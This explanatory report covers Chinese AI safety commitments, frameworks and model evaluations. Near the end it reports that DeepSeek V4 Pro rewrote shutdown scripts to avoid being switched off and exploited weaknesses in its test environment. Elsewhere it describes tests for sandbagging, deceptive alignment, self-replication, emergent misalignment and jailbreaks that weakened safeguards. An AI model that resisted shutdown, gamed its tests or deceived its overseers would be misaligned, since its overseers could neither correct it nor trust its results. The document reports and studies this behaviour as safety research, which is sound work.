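In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety and security, set up specialised teams, and manage risk from development through to use. Each also promises to set "realistic safety risk baselines" and to take appropriate safety measures when it releases open-source models. The Seoul text has no specific line on open source, which Singer considers a real difference given how much Chinese developers depend on open models. But the alliance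 does not define "appropriate", and each company sets its own baselines.

The second commitment is to have experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, known as red-teaming, before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the tests should concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These priorities suit a company that sells models to hospitals and banks. The clause does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or models that deceive their testers, so a company can leave all of these out of its tests and still meet the commitment.

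Under the third commitment, on data protection, companies will watch for data poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material in the training data to change how a model behaves. They will also encrypt the data their services handle and restrict access to it, so that a model does not reveal one customer's secrets to another. The fourth commitment covers infrastructure, the hardware and software that AI systems run on. It calls for regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in as an intruder would, and for a plan that assigns responsibility when something goes wrong. Most large technology companies would need these infrastructure measures even if they did not build language models.

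Under the fifth commitment, companies will disclose how they govern safety and explain a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They may use the model's documentation or a service agreement to warn the public of risks. The commitment does not require them to publish test results.

The sixth commitment, on research, comes closest to the dangers that Yao and his colleagues had been warning about. Companies promise to study the risks of new applications such as AI agents and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. The text lists bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" among these risks. Under the commitment, companies should assess the risks and share their findings, but it sets no deadline or minimum effort.

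### No thresholds and no duty to stop

The largest omission is the central idea of the Seoul Commitments, that companies should set thresholds for severe risks and hold back any model that exceeds one. Under the alliance's commitments, if a company found in testing that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon, it could describe the problem in the model's documentation and publish the weights. A critic could argue that the company had not taken "appropriate" measures for an open release, but could not point to a threshold that the company had promised not to exceed.

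Singer infers a political reason: red lines may have looked too restrictive because Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy and was trying to show that it would not repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The drafters have left some room for a stricter reading, since a company could treat its "baseline" as a threshold.

CAICT has encouraged companies in that direction. When it asked signatories in early 2025 how they were carrying out the pledge, it referred them to two frontier safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. CAICT went further in its January 2026 report, which advises developers to define how much frontier risk they are prepared to accept. Its example of a threshold for catastrophic risk again comes from an American company, OpenAI. For the more familiar kind of red line, it cites Alibaba, which checks its products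 for problems with personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.

The pledge also has no means of enforcement. Companies accept the "oversight of all stakeholders", but the text gives no outsider the right to inspect a model or see a test report, and it sets no penalty for breaking a promise.

### What companies disclosed in 2025

CAICT followed up by giving signatories until 15 March 2025 to send in details such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used in evaluations. In July, 18 companies made disclosures, and CAICT and the AIIA put 43 examples of good practice on a new website. Topics include the organisation of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. One example per company for each of the six commitments would have made 108, but CAICT describes the 43 as typical practices, so it may have selected or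 merged them. Concordia AI found the summaries rather generic and learned little from them about how any single company worked.

CAICT's January 2026 report describes specific measures at some signatories, though it does not tie each example to the July disclosures. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines that sort AI risks by whether they arise in infrastructure, in providing a service or in using one. A Tencent laboratory built a tool that scans for known weaknesses in 30 kinds of software components used to run AI. The speech-technology company iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and looks for ways an intruder could get past its access controls. Ant Group, the payments company, added filters to a financial assistant to recognise what users intend and restrict its answers.

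These measures are useful, and most of them fall under the commitments on teams and infrastructure, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk. CAICT's examples of tests for models that deceive their overseers all come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Apollo Research and other foreign groups. Some signatories may have done such work without publicising it, but CAICT was compiling a guide to good practice for Chinese industry and had good reason to include a Chinese example if it knew of one.

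Nobody outside the companies has publicly checked the disclosures. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that tests, trial environments and cooperation with third parties could in future verify companies' statements. It also acknowledged that the industry has no agreed safety benchmark, so results from different institutions are hard to compare. CAICT worked with more than 30 organisations to develop the AIIA's own benchmark, which contains over a million test items. The original version covered prohibited content, data security and social ethics. A 2025 update added frontier risks as one of five areas.

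### The dispute over a second round

At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CAICT presented a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. The first five commitments stayed essentially the same. The sixth now calls for companies to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations, but it does not define either term. Concordia noticed that the drafters had removed the references to agents and embodied AI. The phrase "uncontrollable elements" is also gone. The new clause is therefore stronger than the old one on misuse but weaker on loss of control, even though scientists at the same conference were warning about it. A new seventh commitment covers international exchanges on risk, public education and training in AI skills.

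AI Frontiers treated the Framework as a second round of commitments and said DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from it. DeepSeek's absence would be worrying if it had signed in December and refused in July. One reader objected that the Framework was the alliance's plan for future work, which companies could not have signed yet, and that DeepSeek had just reported on how it was carrying out the original pledge.

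CAICT published the full text with its announcement, and neither account fits it completely. The Framework sets out seven promises in the same form as the original six, so it is more than a work plan. But it names the members of CnAISDA as its initiators, and these are research institutions, not companies. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, released it with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state think tank. The text carries no company signatures, so DeepSeek's absence does not show that it refused to sign.

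As far as the public record shows, DeepSeek also remained a signatory of the first pledge. Concordia described the five newcomers as joining the original 17, and CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026. But CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies that made disclosures, so it does not show whether DeepSeek was one of them.

CAICT announced that it would work with the signatory companies to put the Framework into practice through disclosures and testing, but it did not say that those companies had accepted the new wording. A company that signed in December 2024 could reasonably argue that it had promised to study agents and robots but had never promised to prevent misuse in high-risk fields.

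### ByteDance's safety department

Companies can easily set up a safety team, as the first commitment requires, but making it effective is harder. According to CAICT's report, the people in charge of AI safety in large companies usually belong to one business department but need the cooperation of researchers, engineers and lawyers elsewhere in the company. Signatories have organised the work in different ways. DeepSeek, for example, has an ethics committee.

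ByteDance reorganised its safety work in October 2026. According to an internal email obtained by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, its AI research unit, Seed, is creating a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that Yan Lin will lead it and answer to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The existing Responsible AI team will move into the department, along with some employees who worked on chat models. The coverage does not link the new department to the AIIA pledge.

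The department's remit goes well beyond the pledge. Its staff will write specifications for how models should behave, train models to follow them, run safety evaluations, build safeguards and monitor risks. They are to keep AI agents within the limits users have authorised. They will also work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the AIIA's text does not mention. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) adds that the department will prepare for unforeseen threats and work more openly with outside researchers and evaluators.

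The day after the email became public, Seed advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised the department computing power comparable to that of the teams that build its frontier models, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). That may be the most significant detail, because safety researchers need enough chips to run large experiments on the newest models. But the promise was made in a job advertisement, and ByteDance has not published the department's budget or total staff.

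The Paper called Seed the first frontier laboratory in China to set up a separate department for safety and alignment. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes another ByteDance department with "safety" in its name, which mainly collects, generates, cleans and checks training data. That department, led by former TikTok executive Wang Yinglei, ranks alongside Seed in the company's structure, whereas the alignment department is part of Seed.

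In that position, Yan's staff will work close to the people who train the models and can influence a model long before its release, when changes are easier. But they will depend on the executive whose job is to produce competitive models. News coverage of the email mentions no power for Yan to delay or block a release and no separate reporting line to ByteDance's top management. If the department found a dangerous ability in a model shortly before launch, the decision would probably fall to Wu.

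## The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI risk framework

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. Concordia AI described it as China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from such models. The framework centres on thresholds for severe risks. A developer who follows it decides in advance which outcomes are intolerable, tests each model for signs that it could cause them, and restricts or halts the model if the signs appear. Chinese companies that signed the industry alliance's pledge in December 2024 had not committed to any such thresholds.

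The laboratory applied the method to 18 models the same month and published tests of 13 newer ones in February 2026. Version 2.0 of the framework came out in July 2026, and in November Concordia and Zhipu added a companion for open-weight models, though developers are not required to follow either document.

### The AI-45° Law

The framework builds on the "45-degree law", a principle for AI developers that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, presented at the World AI Conference in July 2024, a year before the framework. Zhou co-wrote a position paper on it that December, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). On a graph with a system's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis, equal progress in both produces a 45-degree line. Yang and colleagues argue that development should stay close to this line but has dropped far below it.

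They call the result "crippled AI", powerful but fragile, and blame developers' habit of building a model first and only then looking for weaknesses to patch. A defence designed for image recognition does not transfer easily to speech or text, and guardrails added at the end often make a system less flexible or harder to use.

The graph also has a red danger area at the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low. For this area, Yang and colleagues adopted the five red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had proposed in Beijing in March 2024. A yellow line marks an earlier warning point. Developers need only basic testing for systems below it, but more rigorous tests and stronger safeguards for those above it. Yang and colleagues meant this to complement company policies such as Anthropic's.

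Most of the paper sets out a three-layer research programme for getting back to the line. In the first layer, developers train a model on examples that reflect human values. In the second, they make its reasoning traceable so that people can check and correct it while the model is working. In the third, the system assesses its own decisions and what would have happened had it chosen differently. Yang and colleagues put open models of the time, such as Llama and Qwen, on the lowest of five levels of trustworthiness. They put OpenAI's o1 one level higher because it did some safety checking as it reasoned.

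The law is less precise than its geometry suggests. The angle of a line depends on the scale of the axes, so stretching the capability axis makes the same progress look flatter. To show that safety is rising as fast as capability, a developer would need comparable units for the two, and nobody has a way to convert a better mathematics score into a higher rate of refusing dangerous requests. Yang and colleagues also allow some deviation from the line without saying how much. A company could not use the law alone to decide whether to release a model.

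It works better as a political formula. It does not require anyone to slow down, because a developer can return to the line by speeding up safety work, and it fits the government's habit of pairing development with safety. Huo Fupeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, singled it out at the July 2025 conference as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

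### From a list of dangers to a decision

The framework has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing a model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk, and governing the whole process. The laboratory's project site, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts risks by their source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders. Loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control, though the category also includes people gradually giving up oversight. Accidents come from operators' errors or a model's misjudgements, especially in critical infrastructure, where a single failure can set off others. Systemic risks arise when institutions cannot cope with the way society uses AI.

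For testing, the laboratory chose seven more specific areas, which it lists in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its first technical report:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research and development, in which AI systems work on AI without proper human control
- self-replication
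- collusion between AI agents

None of the seven deals with accidents.

A red line is an outcome the developer treats as unacceptable, and a yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could lead to it. To connect the two, the developer considers what the laboratory calls the deployment environment (where people will use the model), the threat source (who or what could cause the harm) and the enabling capability (which abilities would make the harm possible).

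In the biological case, the threat source could be someone who wants to make a weapon but lacks the laboratory skill. The relevant ability is troubleshooting, because a model that can find the mistake in a failed experiment removes a barrier that would otherwise stop them. The environment determines how easily they can get this help, since a supervised service can refuse requests and close accounts. The corresponding red line in the AI-45° paper is "assisting weapon development".

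In self-replication, the threat source can be the model itself. The laboratory is concerned about an AI agent that installs a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision, including its weights, code and the software it runs on. The red line in the AI-45° paper is "autonomous replication or improvement". The relevant features of the environment are the agent's permissions and the computers it can reach. A model capable of self-replication is less dangerous in a sealed test environment than on a company network.

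Developers should look for yellow-line signs before they train a model, before they release it and for as long as people use it, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the companion that Concordia and Zhipu wrote. The results put the model in one of three zones, and each zone comes with a decision:

| Zone | Rule in the 2025 technical report | Rule for open weights in Tse and colleagues |
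|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring. | Publish the weights, provided the risk stays acceptable even after others modify the model. |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment. | Release in stages, give access to vetted users, or offer an online service while considering whether to publish the weights. |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough. | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess the model. |

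A developer can move a model from yellow to green by adding safeguards and testing it again. If the result is red, the developer must stop, which the industry alliance's pledge never requires. But the developer still applies the rule to its own model and has a commercial interest in the result.

### The first round of tests, July 2025

For its first report, the laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, nine from American companies and one from Mistral in France. Thirteen were open models. The laboratory first measured their general ability in areas such as coding, mathematics and tool use, to see whether stronger models were also riskier. It also compared standard models with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

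The risk tests for cyber offence required a model to break into a practice server and find a hidden piece of text. A harder version required it to analyse a weakness and build a working attack by itself. The biological and chemical tests measured a model's knowledge, its skill at troubleshooting a procedure, and whether it refused when it should. The persuasion tests measured how far a model could shift the opinions of people or other models in conversation. The deception tests checked whether a model contradicted its own beliefs under pressure, and whether it did badly on purpose to hide its abilities.

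No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but several reasoning models reached the yellow zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper tests to say more. It tested collusion without assigning zones, because that risk depends on more than the ability of a single model.

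The green result for AI research comes from a test of whether a model pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. Such deception is a serious danger, but the test did not measure whether AI systems can speed up their own development, which is what Chinese officials and scientists usually mean when they warn about self-improving AI. The next edition of the report more accurately called the same experiment a "deceptive alignment evaluation".

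The persuasion result exposed a practical problem with the laboratory's rule that yellow models need controlled deployment. Only five of the 18 models were closed, so if most of the 18 were yellow, at least five of the yellow ones must have been open. Anyone could already download those models, so it was too late to control their deployment, and the laboratory had no power over the companies that had published them.

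The researchers also noticed that newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. If the scores are right, the gap that Zhou's law is supposed to close was widening in these areas, even though no model crossed the red lines.

These ratings all depend on the choice of tests. A model can look more dangerous against a practice server with familiar weaknesses than it would be against a well-defended company, and it can look harmless if the test gives it poor tools. A "yellow" rating looks the same whether it rests on a dozen realistic scenarios or a set of exam questions. A model that deliberately underperforms can also be rated green. The laboratory tested for that behaviour, but no test can prove that a model never does it.

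### The second round, February 2026

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of the technical report under the same title on 15 February 2026. It covers 13 models available by the end of January, none of which was in the first round. Eight are Chinese, this time from six companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The other five are from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

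One reason for the update was the speed of AI progress. Liu and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months. By that estimate, task length had roughly doubled between the two rounds, so by the second round the zones from July 2025 were a poor guide to the models available.

For cyber offence, the researchers added 17 complex scenarios to their own benchmark, bringing it to 32 test environments. In a separate set of exercises, models quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that required long planning or reverse engineering complicated software. They tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes. The models tested were from late 2025, and developers had a strong commercial reason to fix this weakness,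 since an agent that cannot recover from errors is also of little use for ordinary programming.

The team also tried to use the same abilities for defence. It repeatedly set an attacking model against a defending one, so that each successful attack exposed a weakness for the defending model to fix. The defending models became better at fixing weaknesses.

Newer reasoning models were significantly more persuasive than the previous generation. The experiments measured how well one model could change another's position, and special training reduced the shift by up to 62 per cent without making the models less capable in general. This training makes a model harder to persuade, which helps an agent deal with manipulative messages but doesn't protect a person talking to a persuasive model.

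Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Liu and colleagues found that if only 1 to 5 per cent of these examples were bad, the model could become dishonest in unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Biased feedback from users could have a similar effect. Lowering the share of bad examples made the models only slightly more honest. Anyone who customises an open model can therefore make it less honest by accident, using a data set that looks clean, and the original developer may never find out.

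Some agents keep a memory of what has worked before and build their own software tools, which raised a related problem. Liu and colleagues call it "misevolution" when such an agent remembers an unsafe shortcut or keeps using a faulty tool it made. Reminding the agent to be careful gave only superficial protection. The researchers also followed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see whether they picked up bad habits from other agents' posts. The team cautiously reported no clear decline in safety.

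For self-replication, the team added a scenario where an agent is short of resources and repeatedly threatened with termination. This is a stress test rather than a forecast, as was the laboratory's earlier experiment with 21 models.

Liu and colleagues updated five of the seven areas, all except collusion and the biological and chemical risks. The laboratory had been least sure of its ratings in biology and chemistry. Seven months later, with a new generation of models on the market, it had still not settled whether most models belonged in the yellow zone for those risks.

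### Version 2.0 and its companion for open weights

Version 2.0 of the framework, from July 2026, keeps the six stages and the three zones. It has red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. The laboratory's technical reports had treated deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication as separate areas.

For a model in the yellow zone, version 2.0 calls for the developer to check who its customers are, restrict the model's inputs and outputs, and oversee where and how customers deploy it. Inside the company, risk committees and review boards make the decisions, and named people are accountable for the results. The three measures for customers depend on the model staying on the developer's servers. Most leading Chinese models are not kept there, so this version of the framework did not suit the companies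 most likely to read it.

Tse and colleagues wrote the companion to fill that gap. Their main conclusion is that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. An open model becomes available to everyone at once, from ordinary users who copy tricks from the internet to well-funded groups with their own engineers. Ordinary users don't need much skill, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for anyone to download.

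Ordinary tests, in which researchers ask a model questions and grade its answers, give only a lower bound on the harm it could do. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own models before release, by fine-tuning them to remove the safeguards and measuring what they can then do. They cite evidence that the gap between the protected and unprotected versions grows as models get larger. By this standard, a green rating for an open model in its original form is little evidence that the versions others make from it will be safe.

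They also want developers to compare each model with what people can already get elsewhere. A model that goes beyond the best closed models needs the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs less. This spares small developers a lot of work, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that every release can look like a small step beyond the last while the total risk keeps rising. They suggest that developers review the trend from time to time and move the threshold if necessary.

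The companion adds society's ability to withstand harm to the framework's three factors. Better computer security, or a rule that DNA synthesis companies must screen orders, would allow a more capable model to stay below the threshold. This is reasonable for a service that operates in one country but harder to apply to open weights, because Tse and colleagues tie the threshold to the resilience of "the receiving society" and a published model reaches every society. A developer in Beijing would have to decide whether to plan for the best-prepared country or the least prepared.

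Of the possible safeguards, Tse and colleagues put the most trust in removing dangerous material before training. In recent studies, models that had never learned the material resisted later tampering much better than models that had learned it and were then trained to suppress it. In one case, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the suppression. These results support the advice in TC260's framework to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. The protection is incomplete, though, because a user can supply the missing information by connecting the model to a search tool or a collection of documents.

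After a developer releases a model's weights, most of the remaining control lies with the websites that host them, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope. These sites can check users and take down dangerous versions. But when someone modifies a model and uploads it again, the original restrictions on its use often disappear. If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, it can only ask others to limit the damage. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when a stranger makes an open model harmful.

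Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of the companion's list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases that risk. The red lines for loss of control still apply, and they promise to add the topic if the evidence changes. A sceptic could answer that nobody can shut down every copy of an open model. There may also be little evidence because few people have looked for it.

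### Who uses the framework

Zhipu is the developer with the closest ties to the framework, because three of its employees helped write the companion. Tse and colleagues present the company's GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release, since Zhipu gave vetted security partners access in August 2026 before it published the weights. They do not report which zone the model was in. DeepSeek uses the framework's red-line categories in its policy on systemic risk. This is a looser commitment than accepting the zones, because a company can agree that biological weapons are a red-line subject and still decide for itself what counts as crossing the line.

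Little evidence supports claims of wider use. Zhou's page on the Tsinghua University website describes the 2025 technical report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but does not name any. The known link is the laboratory's use of the British institute's software for its tests, rather than the institute's use of the report.

The laboratory's position also limits what its ratings can achieve. It tests other developers' models after release, as Concordia AI does separately on its monitoring platform, so even a red result would come when the product was already in use. The laboratory also builds its own models, but neither round of tests included one. It therefore avoids rating its own work, but the only developer with full control over both a model and the framework has not shown in these reports how it applies the framework to its own models.

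National standards are the most promising way for the framework to gain force. Zhou has chaired TC260's working group on AI safety since the spring of 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At its first meeting, on 31 March, he called on members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. His vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology. Zhou would have to persuade them before any of the laboratory's red lines became a standard, and most of their institutions have worked on hacking and illegal content for far longer than on self-replicating models.

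## Concordia AI's risk monitoring of released models

In late 2025, Concordia AI began publishing regular measurements of the risks from leading AI models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax in China. No earlier Chinese platform focused on catastrophic risks. Concordia follows each developer from one generation of models to the next, so its results can show whether a company's latest model is riskier than the one before. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, tested a different set of models in each of its two rounds.

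Concordia wanted to fill a gap in the evidence. Developers test their own models, but they use different methods and nobody outside the company checks the results. One-off tests by outsiders don't show how risks change over time.

### How the risk index works

The platform covers four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each domain a model gets a capability score, for skills that could help cause harm, and a safety score, for how well it refuses harmful requests or otherwise behaves as it should. The risk index combines the two, rising with capability and falling with safety. If both scores run from 0 to 100, the simplest formula of this kind is:

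risk index = capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100

Concordia may weight the two scores differently, but the simple version shows how such an index works. A model with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 70 has an index of 60 × (100 − 70) ÷ 100, or 18. If its successor scores 78 for capability and has the same safety score, the index rises by 30 per cent to 23.4. The index would also reach 23.4 if capability stayed at 60 and safety fell to 61. Readers therefore need both scores to tell why the index rose.

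A very capable model can have a low risk index if its safety score is high. A model that scores 90 for capability and 90 for safety has an index of only 9. That is reassuring if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. But if the weights are open and someone removes the safeguards, so that the safety score drops to 20, the index rises to 72.

Concordia also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the group of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. This method avoids having to weight capability against safety, because it never combines the two scores. In the first report, most models in the group were reasoning models.

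### What the benchmarks measure

The scores come from benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, included these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | The best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year. |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting weaknesses in software | The best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year. |
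| CyBench | Breaking into practice systems to find a hidden text | The best score rose from 25 to 40 in a year. |
| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting laboratory procedures | Four models beat human experts. |
| LAB-Bench-CloningScenarios | Planning DNA cloning experiments | Two models beat human experts. |
| LAB-Bench-SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | The best model scored 71.5, against 79 for humans. |
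| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biological requests | 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of them. |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biological requests | 15% of models refused more than four-fifths of them. |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals | 40% of models scored above 80. |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, and 30% of models scored below 50. |

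The models were better at answering questions about cyberattacks than at carrying them out. The best of them scored close to 90 on the questions but only 40 on CyBench, where a model has to carry out a break-in from start to finish. The two biological refusal tests, SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio, gave very different results for the same industry. A developer that wanted to look careful could truthfully report a good result on SciKnowEval and leave out a poor one on SOSBench-Bio, which is a good reason for an outsider to choose the tests.

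The evidence on loss of control is less direct. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. But a model that lies in a test isn't necessarily trying to escape human control, and testing for dishonesty doesn't rule out unauthorised actions by an honest model.

None of these scores measures actual harm. Someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon, for example, still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. An index built from capability and safety scores also leaves out the cost of running a model. A small model can be more dangerous than a large one with the same scores because far more people can run it.

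Data from real use could help show how well the benchmarks predict harm, but Tse and colleagues point out that developers can't collect it for open models. A lack of reported attacks with an open model is therefore weak evidence that nobody has attempted one.

### A year of record highs

In the first report, the highest risk index reached by any model so far had risen within a year by 31 per cent in cyber offence, 38 per cent in biological risks, 17 per cent in chemical risks and 50 per cent in loss of control. A single model can raise this maximum, and later improvements in safety can't lower it. This makes it a sensible measure for open-weight models, since a dangerous model remains available after its developer has published a safer one, but a poor guide to the risk of the typical model.

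The percentages are also hard to compare between domains. A 50 per cent rise from a low starting point can be smaller, in index points, than a 17 per cent rise from a high one, so the figures don't show that loss of control had become the greatest danger.

Growing capability explains much of the increase. Developers had made their models much better at cyberattacks and laboratory biology without making them correspondingly safer. Reasoning models scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. When safety scores stay the same, the simple formula makes the index grow as fast as capability. The small rise in chemistry fits this explanation, since knowledge relevant to chemical weapons had increased only slightly over the year and refusal rates had barely improved.

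### Chinese models beside GPT and Claude

OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had a low risk index in all four domains throughout the year. They were also the only two families that consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks. The cyber offence, biology and chemistry indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply at first and then fell. The biology index for Tencent's Hunyuan instead climbed steeply.

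The early peaks probably reflect weak safeguards more than high capability, because most of the strongest models were closed. A model no more capable than its rivals can have a higher index only if it is less safe. Chinese models have since remained behind in capability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

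The results don't divide neatly by country. The loss-of-control index for Grok, made by the American company xAI, rose sharply. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies rather than models, gave Anthropic its highest grade in July 2026 and failed xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. On Concordia's platform, apart from the very top models, open and closed models had similar capability and safety scores, although open models did notably worse in biology.

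Companies that run closed models can use filters to block dangerous requests and answers, so tests of GPT and Claude through their companies' services may measure the filters as well as the models. The results still reflect what users of those services encounter, since users can't remove the filters. But the filters make it harder to tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic have trained their models to behave better or have added better protection. Concordia later measured the two separately for DeepSeek and found a large difference.

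### Diverging trends and a new version in 2026

Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated, in its announcement of results for the first quarter of 2026, "Frontier AI Risk Trends Are Splitting Apart". One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of requests for help with weapons or hacking and teach the model to refuse them. But an agent that gets around its overseers may have been given a harmless request, so there is nothing obvious to refuse, and the problem appears only in how the agent carries out the task.

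Stagnation doesn't mean that the risk stays the same. If models become more capable and their safety score doesn't move, the index goes up.

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. On 12 August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The rise is much larger than the increases of 17 to 50 per cent in the first report, which used an earlier version of the platform.

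Growth in ability alone could hardly produce such a jump on the old tests. The best models had already scored 88.0 and 91.7 on two of the cyber benchmarks, which left little room for improvement. In the simple formula, the model with 60 for capability and 70 for safety has an index of 18, and a perfect capability score would raise that only to 30. To triple the original index, the model's safety score would also have to fall to 46, yet Concordia had reported in May that safeguards against misuse were getting better. For the three misuse domains, at least, harder tests or a different scale probably account for a good part of the rise.

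A change of method can still uncover a real danger, because tests that give a model better tools and more time may reveal abilities that the old tests missed. The higher figure would then correct an earlier underestimate of the models' risk. Running the same older models through both versions would show how much the method changes their scores. Comparing them with newer models under version 2.0 would then show how much the models themselves differ.

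The threshold also needs careful interpretation. If it marks human expert performance, for example, a model that crosses it can do something that used to require an expert. If it is just a point on the index, its meaning depends on the index's formula. Either way, it doesn't replace the analysis behind the Shanghai framework's red and yellow lines, which also considers who might use a model and where.

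### The assessment that DeepSeek commissioned

In November 2026 Concordia AI published a more detailed study of a single model, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek had commissioned and paid for the work, an unusual step that Stan (2026) reported two days after publication in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. The assessment covers the platform's four domains and adds harmful manipulation. It compares the model with its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

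Concordia tested the model with and without guardrails, the filters and checks that a provider puts around a model. People who download the weights can run it without them.

The model's capabilities were less dangerous than those of the best closed and open models in all five domains. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than humans on some biology benchmarks and could make certain laboratory problems easier to solve. It knew a great deal about chemistry but didn't match the strongest models in the comparison. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It also avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor did, but still clearly less often than the other models.

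The safeguards had improved substantially since the previous version, but when testers used jailbreaks that they adapted to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In the simple formula, a model with 60 for capability and 80 for safety has an index of 12. If an attack lowers the safety score by 50 points, the index rises to 42. A single risk figure for a model therefore means little without a description of how hard the testers tried to break the safeguards.

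The result that drew most attention was that the model, when tested without guardrails, rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With guardrails, it did so in 12 per cent.

Escaping human control would take much more than tampering with a script in a test, and Concordia found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. The tampering is evidence of what the model tends to do when it gets the chance, and it suggests that an operator shouldn't rely on a shutdown mechanism that the model can edit.

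The two percentages are uncertain measures of that tendency. Concordia warned that the model frequently recognised that it was being tested, particularly in the tests of shutdown resistance. The 40 per cent figure would be too low if this made the model behave better than usual, or too high if the model treated the scenario as a game and did what the story seemed to call for. The comparison between 40 and 12 per cent is more informative, though guardrails may affect whether the model recognises the test as well as how it behaves.

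The model also tended to look for shortcuts, such as searching directly for the answers or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment. Concordia found few cases where it had obtained an exact shortcut. When a model does find the answers, its test score overstates its capability.

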